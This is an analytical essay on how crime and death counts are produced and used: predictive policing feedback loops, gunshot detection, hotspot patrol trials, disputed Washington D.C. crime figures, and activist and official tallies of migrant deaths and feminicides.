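In a feedback loop, police patrol where they have recorded the most crime, and their presence there produces more records. Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, but police hold 60 past records from A and 40 from B. Every day they patrol only the district with more records and log 10 incidents there. After ten days they have 160 records from A and still 40 from B, so A appears to have 80 per cent of the crime. B's recent crimes are missing because no officer was there to log them, not because anyone falsified the records.

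The result depends on the patrol rule as well as the data. If police instead divide their time in proportion to the records, they log six incidents a day in A and four in B, and A's share stays at 60 per cent. The original error doesn't grow, but collecting more data will never correct it.

*To predict and serve?* (2016), by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, tested for a feedback loop in Oakland, California. They studied drug offences because a national health survey made it possible to estimate drug use without police records. Drug arrests were about 200 times as common in West Oakland and around International Boulevard as elsewhere, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016), while the survey-based estimate showed drug users spread across the city. Lum and Isaac fed police records from 2010 into the published algorithm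 of PredPol, then the best-known company selling crime forecasts, and simulated its use in 2011. The software would have sent officers back to the same few neighbourhoods and targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would record 20 per cent more crime wherever the software sent them, and its forecasts for those places rose further.

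PredPol adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks, in which one event raises the chance of another nearby. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the formula for the expected rate of incidents in an area at time t:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the area's constant background rate. Each past incident, at time tᵢ, adds an amount that starts at θω and decays at rate ω. The formula doesn't include residents' race or income, but the company estimated every term from logged incidents. The formula therefore forecasts where police will log the next incident, which may not be where the next crime happens.

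According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol replied that it did not forecast drug crimes, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a good defence of the product, but it concedes that drug-crime data can reflect selective enforcement. Others objected that PredPol used crime reports, not arrests. Lum answered in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were crime reports too. The distinction matters little for drug offences, since most reports exist only because an officer found drugs.

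### When the loop runs away

Ensign and colleagues worked out mathematically when such a loop gets out of control. Their model is an urn of balls, with a different colour for each district. Every day police draw a ball, patrol the district of that colour and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. If two districts have equal crime, the long-run mix of colours depends on chance and on the starting balls, so police never learn that the districts are alike. If crime differs at all, the district with more of it eventually gets every patrol. For example, if officers have a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11 per cent chance in the other, dividing patrols in proportion to crime would give the second only about 52 per cent.

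The second district can take a very long time to dominate the records in this model. Ignoring chance, whenever the first district's records multiply by k, the second's multiply by k to the power of 1.1. If both start level, the second reaches 90 per cent of the records only when k^0.1 equals 9, by which point the first district's records have grown about 3.5 billion-fold. The shift is much faster when old records lose influence, as they did in PredPol, which trained on data from a limited period. If records lose 1 per cent of their weight a day, the rate Ensign and colleagues used in simulations, it takes between six and seven years. It is faster still when the districts differ more. With Oakland's figures, nearly all simulated patrols went to the busiest area within 1,000 days, although it should have received 57 or 61 per cent of them, depending on which area it was compared with.

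Victims' reports slow the feedback loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. If half the weight in the data comes from residents who report crime accurately, Ensign and colleagues' equation gives Oakland's busiest area 66 per cent of patrols, when 61 per cent would be correct. An error this small supports PredPol's choice to forecast offences such as car theft, which most victims report. But the calculation wrongly assumes that people everywhere are equally willing to call the police.

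As a remedy, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some records before they reach the forecasting software. The share discarded would be larger for districts that police visit more often. If police spent 60 per cent of their time in district A and 40 per cent in district B, and found six incidents a day in A and four in B, the software would receive 40 per cent of the records from A and 60 per cent of those from B, or 2.4 a day from each.

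| How police divide patrols | Records after ten days (A and B) | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| All patrols go to the district with more records | 160 and 40 | 80% |
| Patrols follow each district's share of records | 120 and 80 | 60% |
| The same split, with some records discarded | About 84 and 64 | 57% |

In the last row, A's share is moving toward the correct 50 per cent. The remedy works only if police sometimes visit both districts, since under the first rule they have no new records from B to keep. It also requires officers to find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search people more aggressively in A, discarding records at random does not remove that bias.

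PredPol's founders had evidence that their algorithm worked. In trials that George Mohler and colleagues published in 2015, its maps predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as those of police analysts. In Los Angeles, patrols that followed the algorithm's maps reduced crime by an average of 7.4 per cent, while patrols that followed the analysts' maps had no clear effect. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) then studied arrests in Los Angeles and, according to The Markup (2021), found that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether software or analysts had chosen the places. This suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts. But both worked from police records, so any bias in those records would have affected both and gone undetected.

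Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020. The company renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023, and its engineers moved to SoundThinking, the maker of the gunshot detector ShotSpotter.

### Forecasting in Britain and Denmark

In February 2025 Amnesty International UK published *Automated Racism*, a report on police software that ranks places or people by their risk of future crime. It found that at least 33 police forces, almost three-quarters of those in the UK, had used such software. Of these, 32 had forecast crime in places and 11 had forecast the behaviour of individuals. Amnesty argued that the data come from discriminatory policing, including stops and searches, and that the forecasts send officers back to the same communities. It called for a ban on the software and, in the meantime, a right to challenge police decisions.

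The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that the public would expect police to concentrate on areas "with the most reported crime", according to The Justice Gap, and that forces were working to improve their data. National Technology News' *UK police accused of using ‘racist’ prediction tools* reported that the council also defended patrols in crime hotspots as an effective deterrent.

Amnesty's argument is strong for drug possession and weaker for burglary, which police learn about mainly from victims. The count of 33 forces covers everything from a map of past burglaries to a score attached to a named person, so it measures how common forecasting is, not how much harm it does.

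But the police chiefs' answer covers only places. Trials of patrols in high-crime streets don't support scoring individuals, which Chicago's police did. According to Computer Weekly, the law lecturer Daragh Murray told Amnesty that such scores amount to stereotyping because they rest on correlations. A false prediction about a person can also harm them by leading officers to visit them repeatedly.

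The British government has continued to invest in forecasting. In August 2025 it announced an interactive map intended to show where crime is likely to happen, with prototypes planned for April 2026 and the map due by 2030. In January 2026 it announced a national centre for police AI. The European Union, by contrast, has restricted some uses of forecasting. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality. Police may still forecast where crime will happen and use software to support a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime.

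Denmark is exempt from this ban because it does not take part in some EU rules on policing. Its police bought a system called POL-INTEL from the American company Palantir after a gunman killed two people in Copenhagen in 2015. In 2017, parliament changed the law to let the police analyse information across separate databases. Palantir's software turns files into objects, such as a person, a car or an address, and shows the links between them. An officer can start with one name and follow the links to others.

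In *A World of Palantir* (2024), Vasilis Galis and Bjorn Karlsson argue that this design helps to create the reality that police act on. People decide which objects and links the system recognises, but officers may treat the result as fact. A link can also be harder to contest than a forecast, which critics can compare with what later happened. Two people may really share an address, and the doubtful step is the officer's inference that this makes one of them suspicious. Galis and Karlsson's analysis explains how the platform can shape police judgement, but it does not measure how often that judgement is wrong, which would require records of what officers searched for and did next.

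### Alerts from rooftop microphones

ShotSpotter counts gunfire without relying on residents to call the police, since many don't. Microphones on buildings and lamp posts pick up a bang, and software estimates where it came from by comparing when the sound reached each microphone. Company staff listen to the recording and send police an alert, usually within a minute.

Chicago's inspector general examined 50,176 alerts from the city's gunshot-detection microphones between January 2020 and May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1 per cent. The inspector general also found that some officers had cited frequent alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or frisking someone. Earlier alerts had thus become grounds for suspecting people who happened to be nearby on another day. The microphones were in 12 of the city's 22 police districts, mostly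 where Black and Hispanic people lived, so residents elsewhere could not come under suspicion in this way.

The company says that its system is 97 per cent accurate and that a lack of evidence does not prove nobody fired a gun. The 97 per cent and the 9.1 per cent can both be correct. The 97 per cent comes from an analysis the company paid for, which counts only the mistakes that police departments report. Officers who find an empty street may have no reason to report a mistake. The 9.1 per cent leaves out real shots after which the gunman drove off and nobody found a cartridge case. The true share of alerts caused by gunfire is somewhere in between, and tests with known gunshots and fireworks would measure it better.

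In 2024, New York's comptroller, who audits the city's spending, used a measure similar to the inspector general's. Police answered 940 alerts in June 2023 and confirmed 13 per cent of them as shootings. This measure may be more useful than the accuracy rate to a city deciding whether to pay, since officers spend time on every alert, whatever caused the noise.

The evidence that ShotSpotter alerts reduce violence is weak. Mitchell Doucette and colleagues compared 68 large metropolitan counties between 1999 and 2016 and found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. In Kansas City and Chicago, Eric Piza and colleagues found that the system helped police collect evidence but did not clearly reduce shootings. Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares calculated that Chicago's police arrived at emergency calls nearly two minutes later once they also had to answer the alerts. A fast alert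 can still save a wounded person when nobody has called for help, a benefit that would not show up in studies of crime rates. Chicago switched the system off in September 2024.

### What trials of concentrated patrols found

Much better evidence supports concentrating patrols in high-crime places. In most cities, crime clusters on a few streets, and researchers have randomly chosen which of those streets get extra officers. Random choice breaks the feedback loop. The patrolled streets and the others start the trial with similar crime and records, so a later difference is probably due to the patrols.

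In Minneapolis in the late 1980s, Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd had police spend about two to three times as long in half of 110 small hotspots as in the other half. Police received 6 to 13 per cent fewer calls about crime in the hotspots with more policing, and observers saw about half as much disorder there. In the summer of 2009, Jerry Ratcliffe and colleagues tested foot patrols in 60 violent areas of Philadelphia. Over three months, recorded violent crime fell by 23 per cent compared with 60 similar areas. The researchers estimated that the patrols prevented 90 violent crimes but pushed 37 into nearby streets, a net reduction of 53.

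Anthony Braga and colleagues reviewed 65 studies of hot spots policing in 2019 and found that crime fell in 62 of 78 tests. Braga and Weisburd later put the average reduction at about 16 per cent. Crime in nearby areas was more likely to fall than to rise. The main reason for caution is a much larger trial that Christopher Blattman and colleagues ran on 1,919 streets in Bogotá. Some property crime appeared to move to nearby streets, and they calculated that extra patrols and better city services together had cut total crime by no more than 2 or 3 per cent.

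These results are evidence against Amnesty's claim that such policing does not lower crime, at least for patrols in small places. But most trials measure crime and not the harm patrols do to residents. In Philadelphia, officers on foot patrol also made 64 per cent more pedestrian stops. If most of the people stopped had done nothing wrong, as in New York, then the 53 prevented crimes came with many needless stops, and no one weighed the two against each other. Few trials last long enough to show whether residents come to trust the police less and report fewer crimes, which would make the patrols look more successful than they were.

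In a trial in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, Weisburd and colleagues randomly assigned some hotspot officers to intensive training in treating people fairly and respectfully. These officers made about 60 per cent fewer arrests than the others, and crime in their hotspots was 14 per cent lower. Police can therefore reduce crime in a high-ranked street while adding fewer arrests to the database.

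The trials also mostly compare extra police with ordinary policing, though a city could respond to the same map in other ways. A count of robberies can identify the street that needs help, but it doesn't show that the help should be a patrol rather than better lighting, for example. Aaron Chalfin and colleagues studied temporary floodlights that New York assigned at random to public housing estates, and estimated that the lights reduced serious outdoor crime at night by about 36 per cent.

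### The takeover of Washington's police

On 11 August 2025 President Trump used crime figures to justify declaring a crime emergency in Washington, D.C., taking control of the city's police under a law that allows this for a limited time, and deploying the National Guard.

The city's recorded homicides rose sharply to 274 in 2023, the most in 26 years, according to Axios' *Trump's D.C. crime claims don't match the data* (2025). They then fell by 32 per cent in 2024. By the day of the order, there had been 98 homicides that year, 12 per cent fewer than at the same point the year before, and violent crime was down 26 per cent.

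In the White House's *Declaring a Crime Emergency in the District of Columbia* (2025), Trump relied on the level of crime, citing a homicide rate of 27.54 per 100,000 residents in 2024, higher than in any state, and a vehicle theft rate more than three times the national average. The comparison with states favored his case because, as JURIST's *Trump declares crime emergency in DC, places police under federal control* (2025) pointed out, states include suburbs and countryside, where crime is usually lower. Even so, the Council on Criminal Justice, an independent research group, found more violence in Washington than in the average large city it tracked. Trump was right that the city was unusually violent, but wrong to write of "rising violence".

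Three days later he said that the police "are giving us phony crime stats". Yet the homicide rate in his own order matches the 187 homicides those police recorded for 2024, divided by the city's population. The homicide count could be right even if other figures were false, because killings are harder to hide than lesser crimes. But when FactCheck.org asked the White House for evidence, the White House pointed only to a news report that the police had suspended one district commander for allegedly altering figures, which the commander denied (*Assessing Claims About the Reliability of D.C. Crime Data*, 2025).

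Jeff Asher, an independent crime analyst, told FactCheck.org that the homicide figures were very reliable because they agreed with separate records, including the health department's. He thought the police website probably exaggerated the fall in other crimes. Robberies had fallen fairly evenly across the city, so a single commander could not explain the fall. The size of the fall in violent crime also depended on which offences were counted. The city's daily figures cover nine offences and leave out serious assaults without weapons. According to Tampa Free Press' *‘Deflated’ Numbers*, they showed violent crime falling by 35 per cent in 2024, while the FBI's broader count showed a fall of only about 10 per cent.

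### What the investigators found

Republicans on the House Oversight Committee interviewed eight current and former district commanders. In *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), the committee's Republican staff accused the police chief, Pamela Smith, of pressing commanders to lower the published figures by any means. One commander had reported a shooting that hit nobody as an assault with a dangerous weapon. Superiors told the commander to record it as endangerment with a firearm, which the daily figures omit.

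The committee's Democrats drew the opposite conclusion from the same interviews five days later. In House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025), all eight commanders say crime had fallen since 2023, and several call the daily figures accurate. One credited patrols in hotspots for much of the decline. Another explained that a commander who hid crimes would lose officers to other districts, which is an incentive to record crime honestly and counters the pressure of meetings like Compstat's. The Republicans had not released the full transcripts, so readers could compare only the quotations each party had chosen. The two accounts are compatible, because crime can fall while some officials exaggerate the fall.

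Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney for the city, reviewed nearly 6,000 police reports and interviewed more than 50 witnesses. She said a significant number of the reports were misclassified but that the conduct did not justify criminal charges, according to Fox News. Nobody can calculate a citywide error rate from this without knowing how her office chose the reports. Witnesses also told her investigators that officials had downgraded crimes for years before Smith took over, according to Fox 5 DC's *MPD crime data reportedly skewed amid 'culture of coercive fear'*. Such downgrading would have distorted the trend only if the practice had changed.

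The undercount had been used to justify the takeover, and Pirro then used it as evidence that the takeover had worked. In Fox 5 DC's *Pirro says Trump reduced DC crime 'more than originally thought'*, she argued that since crime had been higher than reported, Trump must have reduced it by more than anyone had realised. In percentage terms, this follows only if recording improved after the takeover. Suppose crimes fell from 100 to 80. If police recorded 90 of the first 100 and then all 80, the published fall would be 11 per cent and the real one 20. If they missed a tenth both times, they would record 90 and then 72, and the published fall would also be 20 per cent. In neither case would the figures show that Trump caused the decline, which had begun two years earlier.

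Smith resigned in December 2025, denying that she had manipulated figures. A 554-page internal police investigation found that officials had reclassified hundreds of crimes as lesser offences, according to The Washington Times (2026). The department proposed to dismiss 13 senior officials. Newsday (2026) reported that by late July 2026, 11 of them were still on leave and two had left the department. The investigators did not find that Smith had personally ordered anyone to misclassify a crime, according to NOTUS's *Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting*.

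The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department’s Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026) explains that nobody had stopped the practice because the police had closed their independent unit for checking reports in about 2013 and never replaced it. Errors came to light by luck. In August 2025, for example, a supervisor thought three calls were about one event and told a dispatcher to log them under a single number. The dispatcher asked questions, and the calls turned out to be about three burglaries. The inspector general did not test whether past figures were accurate, so there is still no public estimate of how much crime Washington's police left out.

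Better recording may already be changing the figures. In February 2026 the Metropolitan Police Department began compulsory training in how to classify crimes. Its *2026 Year-to-Date Crime Comparison* (2026) showed 11 homicides by 24 March, down from 31 in the same period of 2025, and 28 per cent fewer robberies. But assaults with a dangerous weapon had risen by 39 per cent, from 162 to 225. The table doesn't show whether assaults really increased while homicides fell, or whether officers stopped downgrading them.

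Emergency calls could help, because a separate city agency classifies them before any officer writes a report. A sudden change in how many calls about armed assaults led to police reports of armed assault would suggest that officers had changed how they recorded these assaults. The inspector general asked the police to include the calls in their new system of checks. The department agreed to rebuild its review unit but declined to have it examine how the agency first classified the calls.

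## When authorities adopt their critics' counts

Authorities can ignore a critic's figure or dispute it, and sometimes they start producing it themselves. When an authority adopts a critical practice for its own purposes, this is called recuperation. Critics can reasonably disagree about whether it means they have won. Heller and Pécoud (2018), in *Counting migrants' deaths at the border*, study the count of people who die trying to reach Europe, which activists began and an intergovernmental agency took up.

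### Which deaths belong on the list

UNITED for Intercultural Action, a European network of anti-racist groups, began its list of deaths in 1993. It gathers cases through its own research and from journalists and local experts. UNITED for Intercultural Action's *About the 'List of Refugee Deaths', Conditions to use the list* mentions 550 member organisations as another source. The list's title attributes the deaths to the "restrictive policies of Fortress Europe". By June 2017 the network had documented 33,305 deaths, including suicides in detention, deaths during expulsions and deaths from lack of health care, as well as drownings.

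Thomas Spijkerboer and colleagues at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam built a much narrower database, Border Deaths. They counted people who died trying to reach southern EU countries, but only if the body was found in Europe or brought there and the authorities registered it. Their total for 1990 to 2013 was 3,188, less than a tenth of UNITED's. Part of the difference is that the database ends before the very deadly crossings of 2014 to 2016.

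The International Organization for Migration (IOM), an intergovernmental body that joined the United Nations system in 2016, began counting migrant deaths after 366 people drowned near the Italian island of Lampedusa on 3 October 2013. Its Missing Migrants Project covers the whole world from 2014 onwards. It counts people who die at a state's external border or on the way to another country, including people lost at sea. It leaves out deaths in immigration detention, after deportation and from exploitation at work.

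| How the person died | UNITED | Border Deaths | IOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowned, and the body reached an Italian morgue | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Drowned, and nobody found the body | Counted | Not counted | Counted |
| Suicide in a European detention centre | Counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| Died in a Libyan detention centre after being caught at sea | Counted | Not counted | Usually not counted |

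These rules affect who seems responsible. When someone dies in a detention centre, the state that detained them has to answer for it and can't blame a smuggler or the weather. If the count excludes such deaths, most of the remaining ones happened at sea or in a desert, often after the person had paid a smuggler. Heller and Pécoud, in *The Politics of Counting Migrants' Deaths in the Mediterranean*, argue that the narrower definition makes rescue and the pursuit of smugglers look like the solution. The broader one draws attention to how governments treat migrants, including those already inside Europe.

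In 2020 the United Nations made IOM's count an official indicator of progress towards "well-managed migration policies". The United Nations' *SDG indicator metadata* (2024) assigns deaths in international waters to the country of departure in the national figures. If a boat from Libya sinks halfway to Italy, the deaths count as Libya's, even if an Italian decision about rescue contributed to them.

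A narrow definition doesn't always protect governments, though. Spijkerboer's team was investigating the harm border control does to people, and it used the narrowest definition of the three. Because local authorities had registered every death in the database, governments could not easily dismiss the figures as activists' guesses. Which deaths a definition leaves out matters more than how narrow it is. IOM counts violent attacks on the journey but omits most deaths in state custody, where responsibility is clearest.

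### From a death toll to a coastguard

A few days after the Lampedusa shipwreck, José Manuel Barroso, then president of the European Commission, said the EU could not accept thousands of deaths at its borders. He announced a larger budget for Frontex, the EU's border agency, and a new surveillance system. Frontex had used the same reasoning before. Its former director claimed that patrols off West Africa had saved hundreds or even thousands of lives by stopping people from sailing to the Canary Islands. Heller and Pécoud reply that migrants had taken this dangerous route because governments were watching the Strait of Gibraltar more closely.

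In the preface to a book also called *Border Deaths* (edited by Cuttitta and Last, 2020), Paolo Cuttitta writes that mainly critics of border policy used to cite the deaths, but policymakers now also cite them to justify the same policies. For example, when two children died shortly after crossing from Mexico, President Trump responded that the Border Patrol needed a wall.

IOM's work in Libya shows how a death toll can lead to a project. In June 2016 IOM announced an 18-month, €1.5 million project, funded by the Dutch government, to help the Libyan coastguard save lives at sea. It would provide equipment, basic infrastructure and training, and help stranded migrants return home. IOM cited a surge in incidents off Libya that May. An IOM bulletin the same month (IOM, 2016) reported the project alongside the year's toll for sea crossings to Europe, 2,859 people dead or missing by 13 June.

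Othman Belbeisi, the head of IOM's mission in Libya, told IOM that his staff had recorded the dead, sympathised with their families and issued statements, but that people had kept drowning. Understandably, he wanted to do more than count deaths, and he wanted more support for the coastguard's rescue work.

On 14 June, days after the Dutch agreement, Amnesty International (2016) published *Refugees shot at by Libyan coastguard before being detained in 'shocking' conditions*. It had interviewed 90 people who survived the crossing to Italy, and at least 20 described shootings and beatings by the coastguard or torture in detention centres. In one case the coastguard left about 120 people on a sinking boat. The interviews took place in May, so IOM's project cannot have caused these abuses. But the coastguard was taking the people it caught to those detention centres, so equipping it was not simply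 a way of saving lives.

IOM's count could not have shown whether such a project saved lives overall. In an invented example, 1,000 people set out and 30 drown. With a stronger coastguard, 500 are caught and sent back, 15 drown, and 20 of those sent back die in detention. Total deaths rise from 30 to 35, but IOM's count falls from 30 to 15 because its rules exclude deaths in detention. A stronger coastguard can also prevent drownings without causing deaths in detention, but a funder who relied on IOM's figures could sincerely report a success in either case.

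### IOM's case for counting

In a 2014 report, IOM gave three reasons for its count. It hoped better data would prompt governments to act. It wanted to learn who was most at risk, partly to warn people against leaving. It also thought families had a right to know what had happened to their relatives. IOM (2026) estimates that the deaths and disappearances have directly affected at least 340,000 family members.

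IOM also argued that governments were reluctant to collect such data because campaigners treated the death toll as evidence against border controls. An organisation that doesn't accuse governments may therefore get more information from them. The argument is reasonable, but it gives IOM a reason to avoid offending the governments that supply its data and much of its money. In August 2026 IOM's deputy director general, Ugochi Daniels, acknowledged that data cannot replace solutions but said there can be no solutions without data, according to UN News' *Migrant deaths climb sharply in 2026, new UN data shows* (2026).

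IOM's own staff have acknowledged the drawbacks of its definition. In *Measuring migrant deaths and disappearances*, Garcia Borja and Black (2021) explain that the project was meant to measure the risks of irregular journeys. They say that leaving out deaths in camps and detention centres can make these places seem safer than travelling. The end of a journey is also hard to define. They mention an Ivorian teenager who died on an Italian quarantine ship a month after his rescue, reportedly because he did not get proper medical care.

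Heller and Pécoud wrote in 2020 that IOM never presents European policies as a cause of deaths. IOM came close to doing so in April 2026, when it reported that arrivals in the Canary Islands had dropped after stronger border cooperation but that journeys there had become longer and riskier. UNITED makes much the same argument but also assigns blame. After at least 56 people died off Senegal and Greece in November, IOM's director general, Amy Pope, blamed smugglers and traffickers and asked governments to open safe, legal routes, according to UN News' *At least 56 migrants die in weekend shipwrecks off Senegal and Greece* (2026).

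### Using IOM's figures against European policy

Heller and Pécoud propose that critics use official statistics "against the grain" rather than leave the numbers to IOM. Their example is *Death by Rescue*, a report that Heller wrote with Lorenzo Pezzani. It examines the end of Mare Nostrum, an Italian navy operation that began in October 2013 and rescued people close to the Libyan coast. Opponents said that rescue encouraged more people to cross. In autumn 2014 the EU let the operation end and launched Triton, a smaller Frontex operation whose main purpose was border control.

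The report combined arrivals recorded by the UN refugee agency with deaths recorded by IOM. Between January and April 2014, 26,644 people crossed and 60 died. In the same months of 2015, 26,228 crossed and 1,687 died. Deaths rose 27-fold, from about 2 to 60 per 1,000 people who either crossed or died. The number of crossings hardly changed, which is evidence against the claim that Mare Nostrum had been attracting migrants.

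The size of the rise depends heavily on two shipwrecks in April 2015 that killed roughly 1,200 people. Without them, the death rate would still have been about eight times as high as the year before. A comparison of two periods can't exclude every other cause, although the researchers found other factors had stayed stable. They also showed that Frontex and others had warned officials that crossings would become more dangerous. These warnings matter as much as the statistics because they show that governments knew the risk when they made the decision.

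European governments could have dismissed a death toll from UNITED, but IOM's report was harder to dismiss because they belong to IOM and it has a reputation for neutrality. IOM also lets anyone download its records, so its adoption of the count gave critics better material than they had before.

### Boats that disappear

UNITED's total had reached 72,813 by June 2026, according to *UNITED just published the 2026 List of Refugee Deaths* (UNITED for Intercultural Action, 2026). The previous year's newsletter, reposted in *List UNITED* (miladyrenoir, 2025), gives 66,519. IOM's total passed 82,000, but it covers the whole world and starts in 2014, so the two organizations' totals cannot be compared directly.

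IOM recorded 7,904 deaths and disappearances in 2025, down from about 9,200 in 2024 (Euronews, 2026). Fewer people attempted dangerous journeys, but IOM also attributed the fall to a lack of information and money for tracking deaths (Cyprus Mail, 2026). Its 2025 figure leaves out at least 1,500 people reported missing whose fate it could not confirm. Adding them would bring the total to about 9,400, which is above the 2024 figure, although that figure must have left out some people too.

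IOM cannot confirm these cases partly because governments withhold information. The Associated Press' *Hundreds of migrants are vanishing in the Mediterranean. Authorities are withholding information* (2026) reports that Tunisia stopped publishing figures on migrants in June 2024. Italy's coastguard issued detailed monthly rescue reports, then made them quarterly, stopped in 2020 and later removed the old ones from its website. After a cyclone in January 2026, the group Refugees in Libya reported more than 1,000 people missing at sea, but authorities neither confirmed nor denied the report. IOM now keeps a separate list of cases it cannot verify.

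IOM's insistence on verification is good practice, but it lets governments lower the main figure by releasing less information. Statistical estimates from overlapping lists would not help much, because a boat that sinks without survivors may not appear on any list.

By 15 September 2026, nearly 2,300 people had died or gone missing on sea routes to Europe, up from nearly 2,000 a year earlier, while arrivals fell by almost 40 per cent to just under 60,000 (Associated Press' *Fewer migrants are reaching Europe by sea but more people are dying* (2026)). That is roughly 4 deaths or disappearances for every 100 arrivals, compared with 2 the year before. But this ratio can rise when coastguards intercept more people, even if the sea is no more dangerous, because those they send back don't count as arrivals.

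The widest disagreement concerns the Atlantic route to the Canary Islands. In Civil MRCC's *Conflicting realities*, Maurice Stierl and Marta Sánchez Dionis compare IOM's count of 1,142 deaths in 2024 with the 9,757 counted by Caminando Fronteras, a Spanish NGO. IOM relies mainly on media reports, while the NGO collects testimony from survivors, relatives and migrants' communities. The NGO's method should find more of the boats that vanish, but the NGO doesn't publish enough detail for anyone else to check its total.

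The president of the Canary Islands cited the NGO's figure in a letter asking the European Commission for more Frontex involvement. So an authority can adopt an activist count directly, without IOM first making it neutral. The same death toll can justify sending more Frontex ships to rescue people or to turn them back. The EU's own rights agency, FRA (2026), recalls its advice that European border guards send enough vessels to places where shipwrecks are likely.

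### Counting feminicide in the Americas

In 1993, the year UNITED began its list, Esther Chávez Cano started collecting newspaper reports of murdered women and girls in Ciudad Juárez, on Mexico's border with the United States. The police were neglecting many of the cases. The anthropologist and legislator Marcela Lagarde later developed the Spanish term *feminicidio*, which, like UNITED's title, named a cause. It covers both the killings and the state's role when officials let the killers go unpunished.

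The Juárez campaign won major legal changes. Mexico passed a national law on violence against women in 2007. In 2009 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held Mexico responsible for failures in the cases of three victims found dead in a Juárez cotton field. Congress made feminicide a federal crime in 2012. The lists helped show that the murders formed a pattern, but the victims' families also spent years protesting and going to court.

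Lagarde's idea became narrower when it entered the criminal code. The code defines feminicide mainly by what the killer did, such as committing sexual violence or making earlier threats, although it also punishes officials who obstruct an investigation. The official figures count only the killings that prosecutors classify as feminicides, which in 2021 were about a quarter of the intentional killings of women. María Salguero, who has mapped cases from news reports since 2016, therefore still has reason to keep her own record.

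In Argentina, the organisation La Casa del Encuentro began an annual count from news reports in 2008, when the state had none. In 2012, activists won a law that made femicide, the term used there, an aggravated form of murder. The first Ni Una Menos ("not one less") march, in June 2015, called for official statistics, among other things, and the Supreme Court began a national register that year. The court counted 225 femicides for 2014, 52 fewer than La Casa del Encuentro's 277.

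### Software built with the people who count

In *Counting Feminicide* (2024), the data scientist Catherine D'Ignazio describes how groups that count feminicides work across the Americas. Someone searches the news for killings, reads the articles, decides whether each case belongs in the count and enters the details, often unpaid and in the evening. D'Ignazio, Silvana Fumega and Helena Suárez Val, who runs a count in Uruguay, started the project Data Against Feminicide to build tools for this work with the groups.

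One tool collects news articles that match an activist group's search terms and uses a classifier to estimate how likely each article is to describe a feminicide. It puts articles about the same case together and emails the likely ones to the group. Activists helped label the articles used to train the classifier, and they still decide what goes into the database. The software is meant to spare them hours of reading irrelevant articles about violence.

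A classifier trained mostly on common cases, such as a woman killed by her partner, can miss less common ones. Harini Suresh, Rajiv Movva and colleagues therefore developed models for particular groups' work, including counts of Indigenous women and of Black women killed by police (*Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML*, 2022). But no model can find a death that journalists ignored, and journalists often ignore the deaths of poor, Indigenous and transgender women.

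### Prison sentences or pensions

Some feminists object that counts of murdered women mainly help governments to expand policing and prisons. A government can respond to a rising total by lengthening sentences, which is quicker than paying for shelters. Longer sentences also give more power to police and courts that had neglected the victims. Other campaigners answer that the original complaint was that killers went unpunished. If the authorities seldom investigate when women are killed, calling for prosecutions is a demand for equal protection.

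Argentina's experience partly supports both sides. The 2012 law made life imprisonment the penalty for femicide, but La Casa del Encuentro counted 282 femicides in 2011 and 286 in 2015. The harsher penalty brought no obvious fall, although two figures from news reports cannot show what would have happened without it. The organisation had also recorded how many children the victims left behind, and it campaigned for a law, passed in 2018, that gives those children a monthly payment. Including the children, whom a murder trial does little to help, made the count useful for something other than punishment.

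Governments can also withdraw official recognition. In January 2025 Argentina's justice minister announced that the government would remove femicide from the criminal code. If a state stops using a category, it will probably stop producing statistics on it too, leaving an independent count as the only way to continue the series.

### What makes a count easy to take over

A death toll is easiest for authorities to adopt when it identifies the victims but not the cause. Almost any politician can deplore the deaths of drowned migrants or murdered women and then propose what they already wanted, whether that is rescue ships, patrols or longer sentences. Putting the cause in the title, as UNITED does, offers little protection, because anyone who quotes the number can leave the title out. The cause is harder to leave out when a count records who was holding each person when they died, or when a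 comparison, like the one in *Death by Rescue*, makes sense only if the policy is mentioned.

A better-funded official producer also has an advantage, even if its definition is worse. IOM has staff around the world and updates its data twice a week, so journalists turn to it. UNITED lost its only stable grant in 2026 and needs €10,000 to keep its campaign office open through 2027. American funding cuts have hurt IOM too, and if it stopped counting, UNITED could hardly replace it.

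Canada provides an example of both advantages. With government funding, the Native Women's Association of Canada had documented 582 missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls by March 2010. The government then declined to keep funding the database and put money into a police centre for missing persons. The national police had access to police files across the country, so they could compile a better count, and in 2014 they published a total of 1,181. But that August the prime minister, Stephen Harper, said that the killings should be viewed as crime and not as a "sociological phenomenon".

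Families and Indigenous organisations kept demanding a national inquiry despite Harper's argument, and the next government set one up in 2016. The inquiry heard from relatives and survivors as well as officials, and in 2019 it blamed the violence on colonial policies and the state's failure to protect Indigenous women.

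## What counting costs communities, and the case for refusing

People who count feminicides or killings by police often live in the communities where these deaths happen. In February 2020 university researchers interviewed one of them, a 21-year-old organiser in South Los Angeles whom they call Manuela. She worked for a community organisation that kept a database of killings by police, and part of her job was to enter details from police reports, court transcripts and legal forms. The database had brought the organisation a good deal of press attention, but Manuela had mixed feelings about it. She warned that recording police violence could traumatise people who already lived with it. Other groups, including university researchers, used the data without helping to pay for its upkeep. Manuela said that "numbers and stories together are closer to the truth," and she thought these groups defeated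 the purpose when they left out the victims' names, as they often did.

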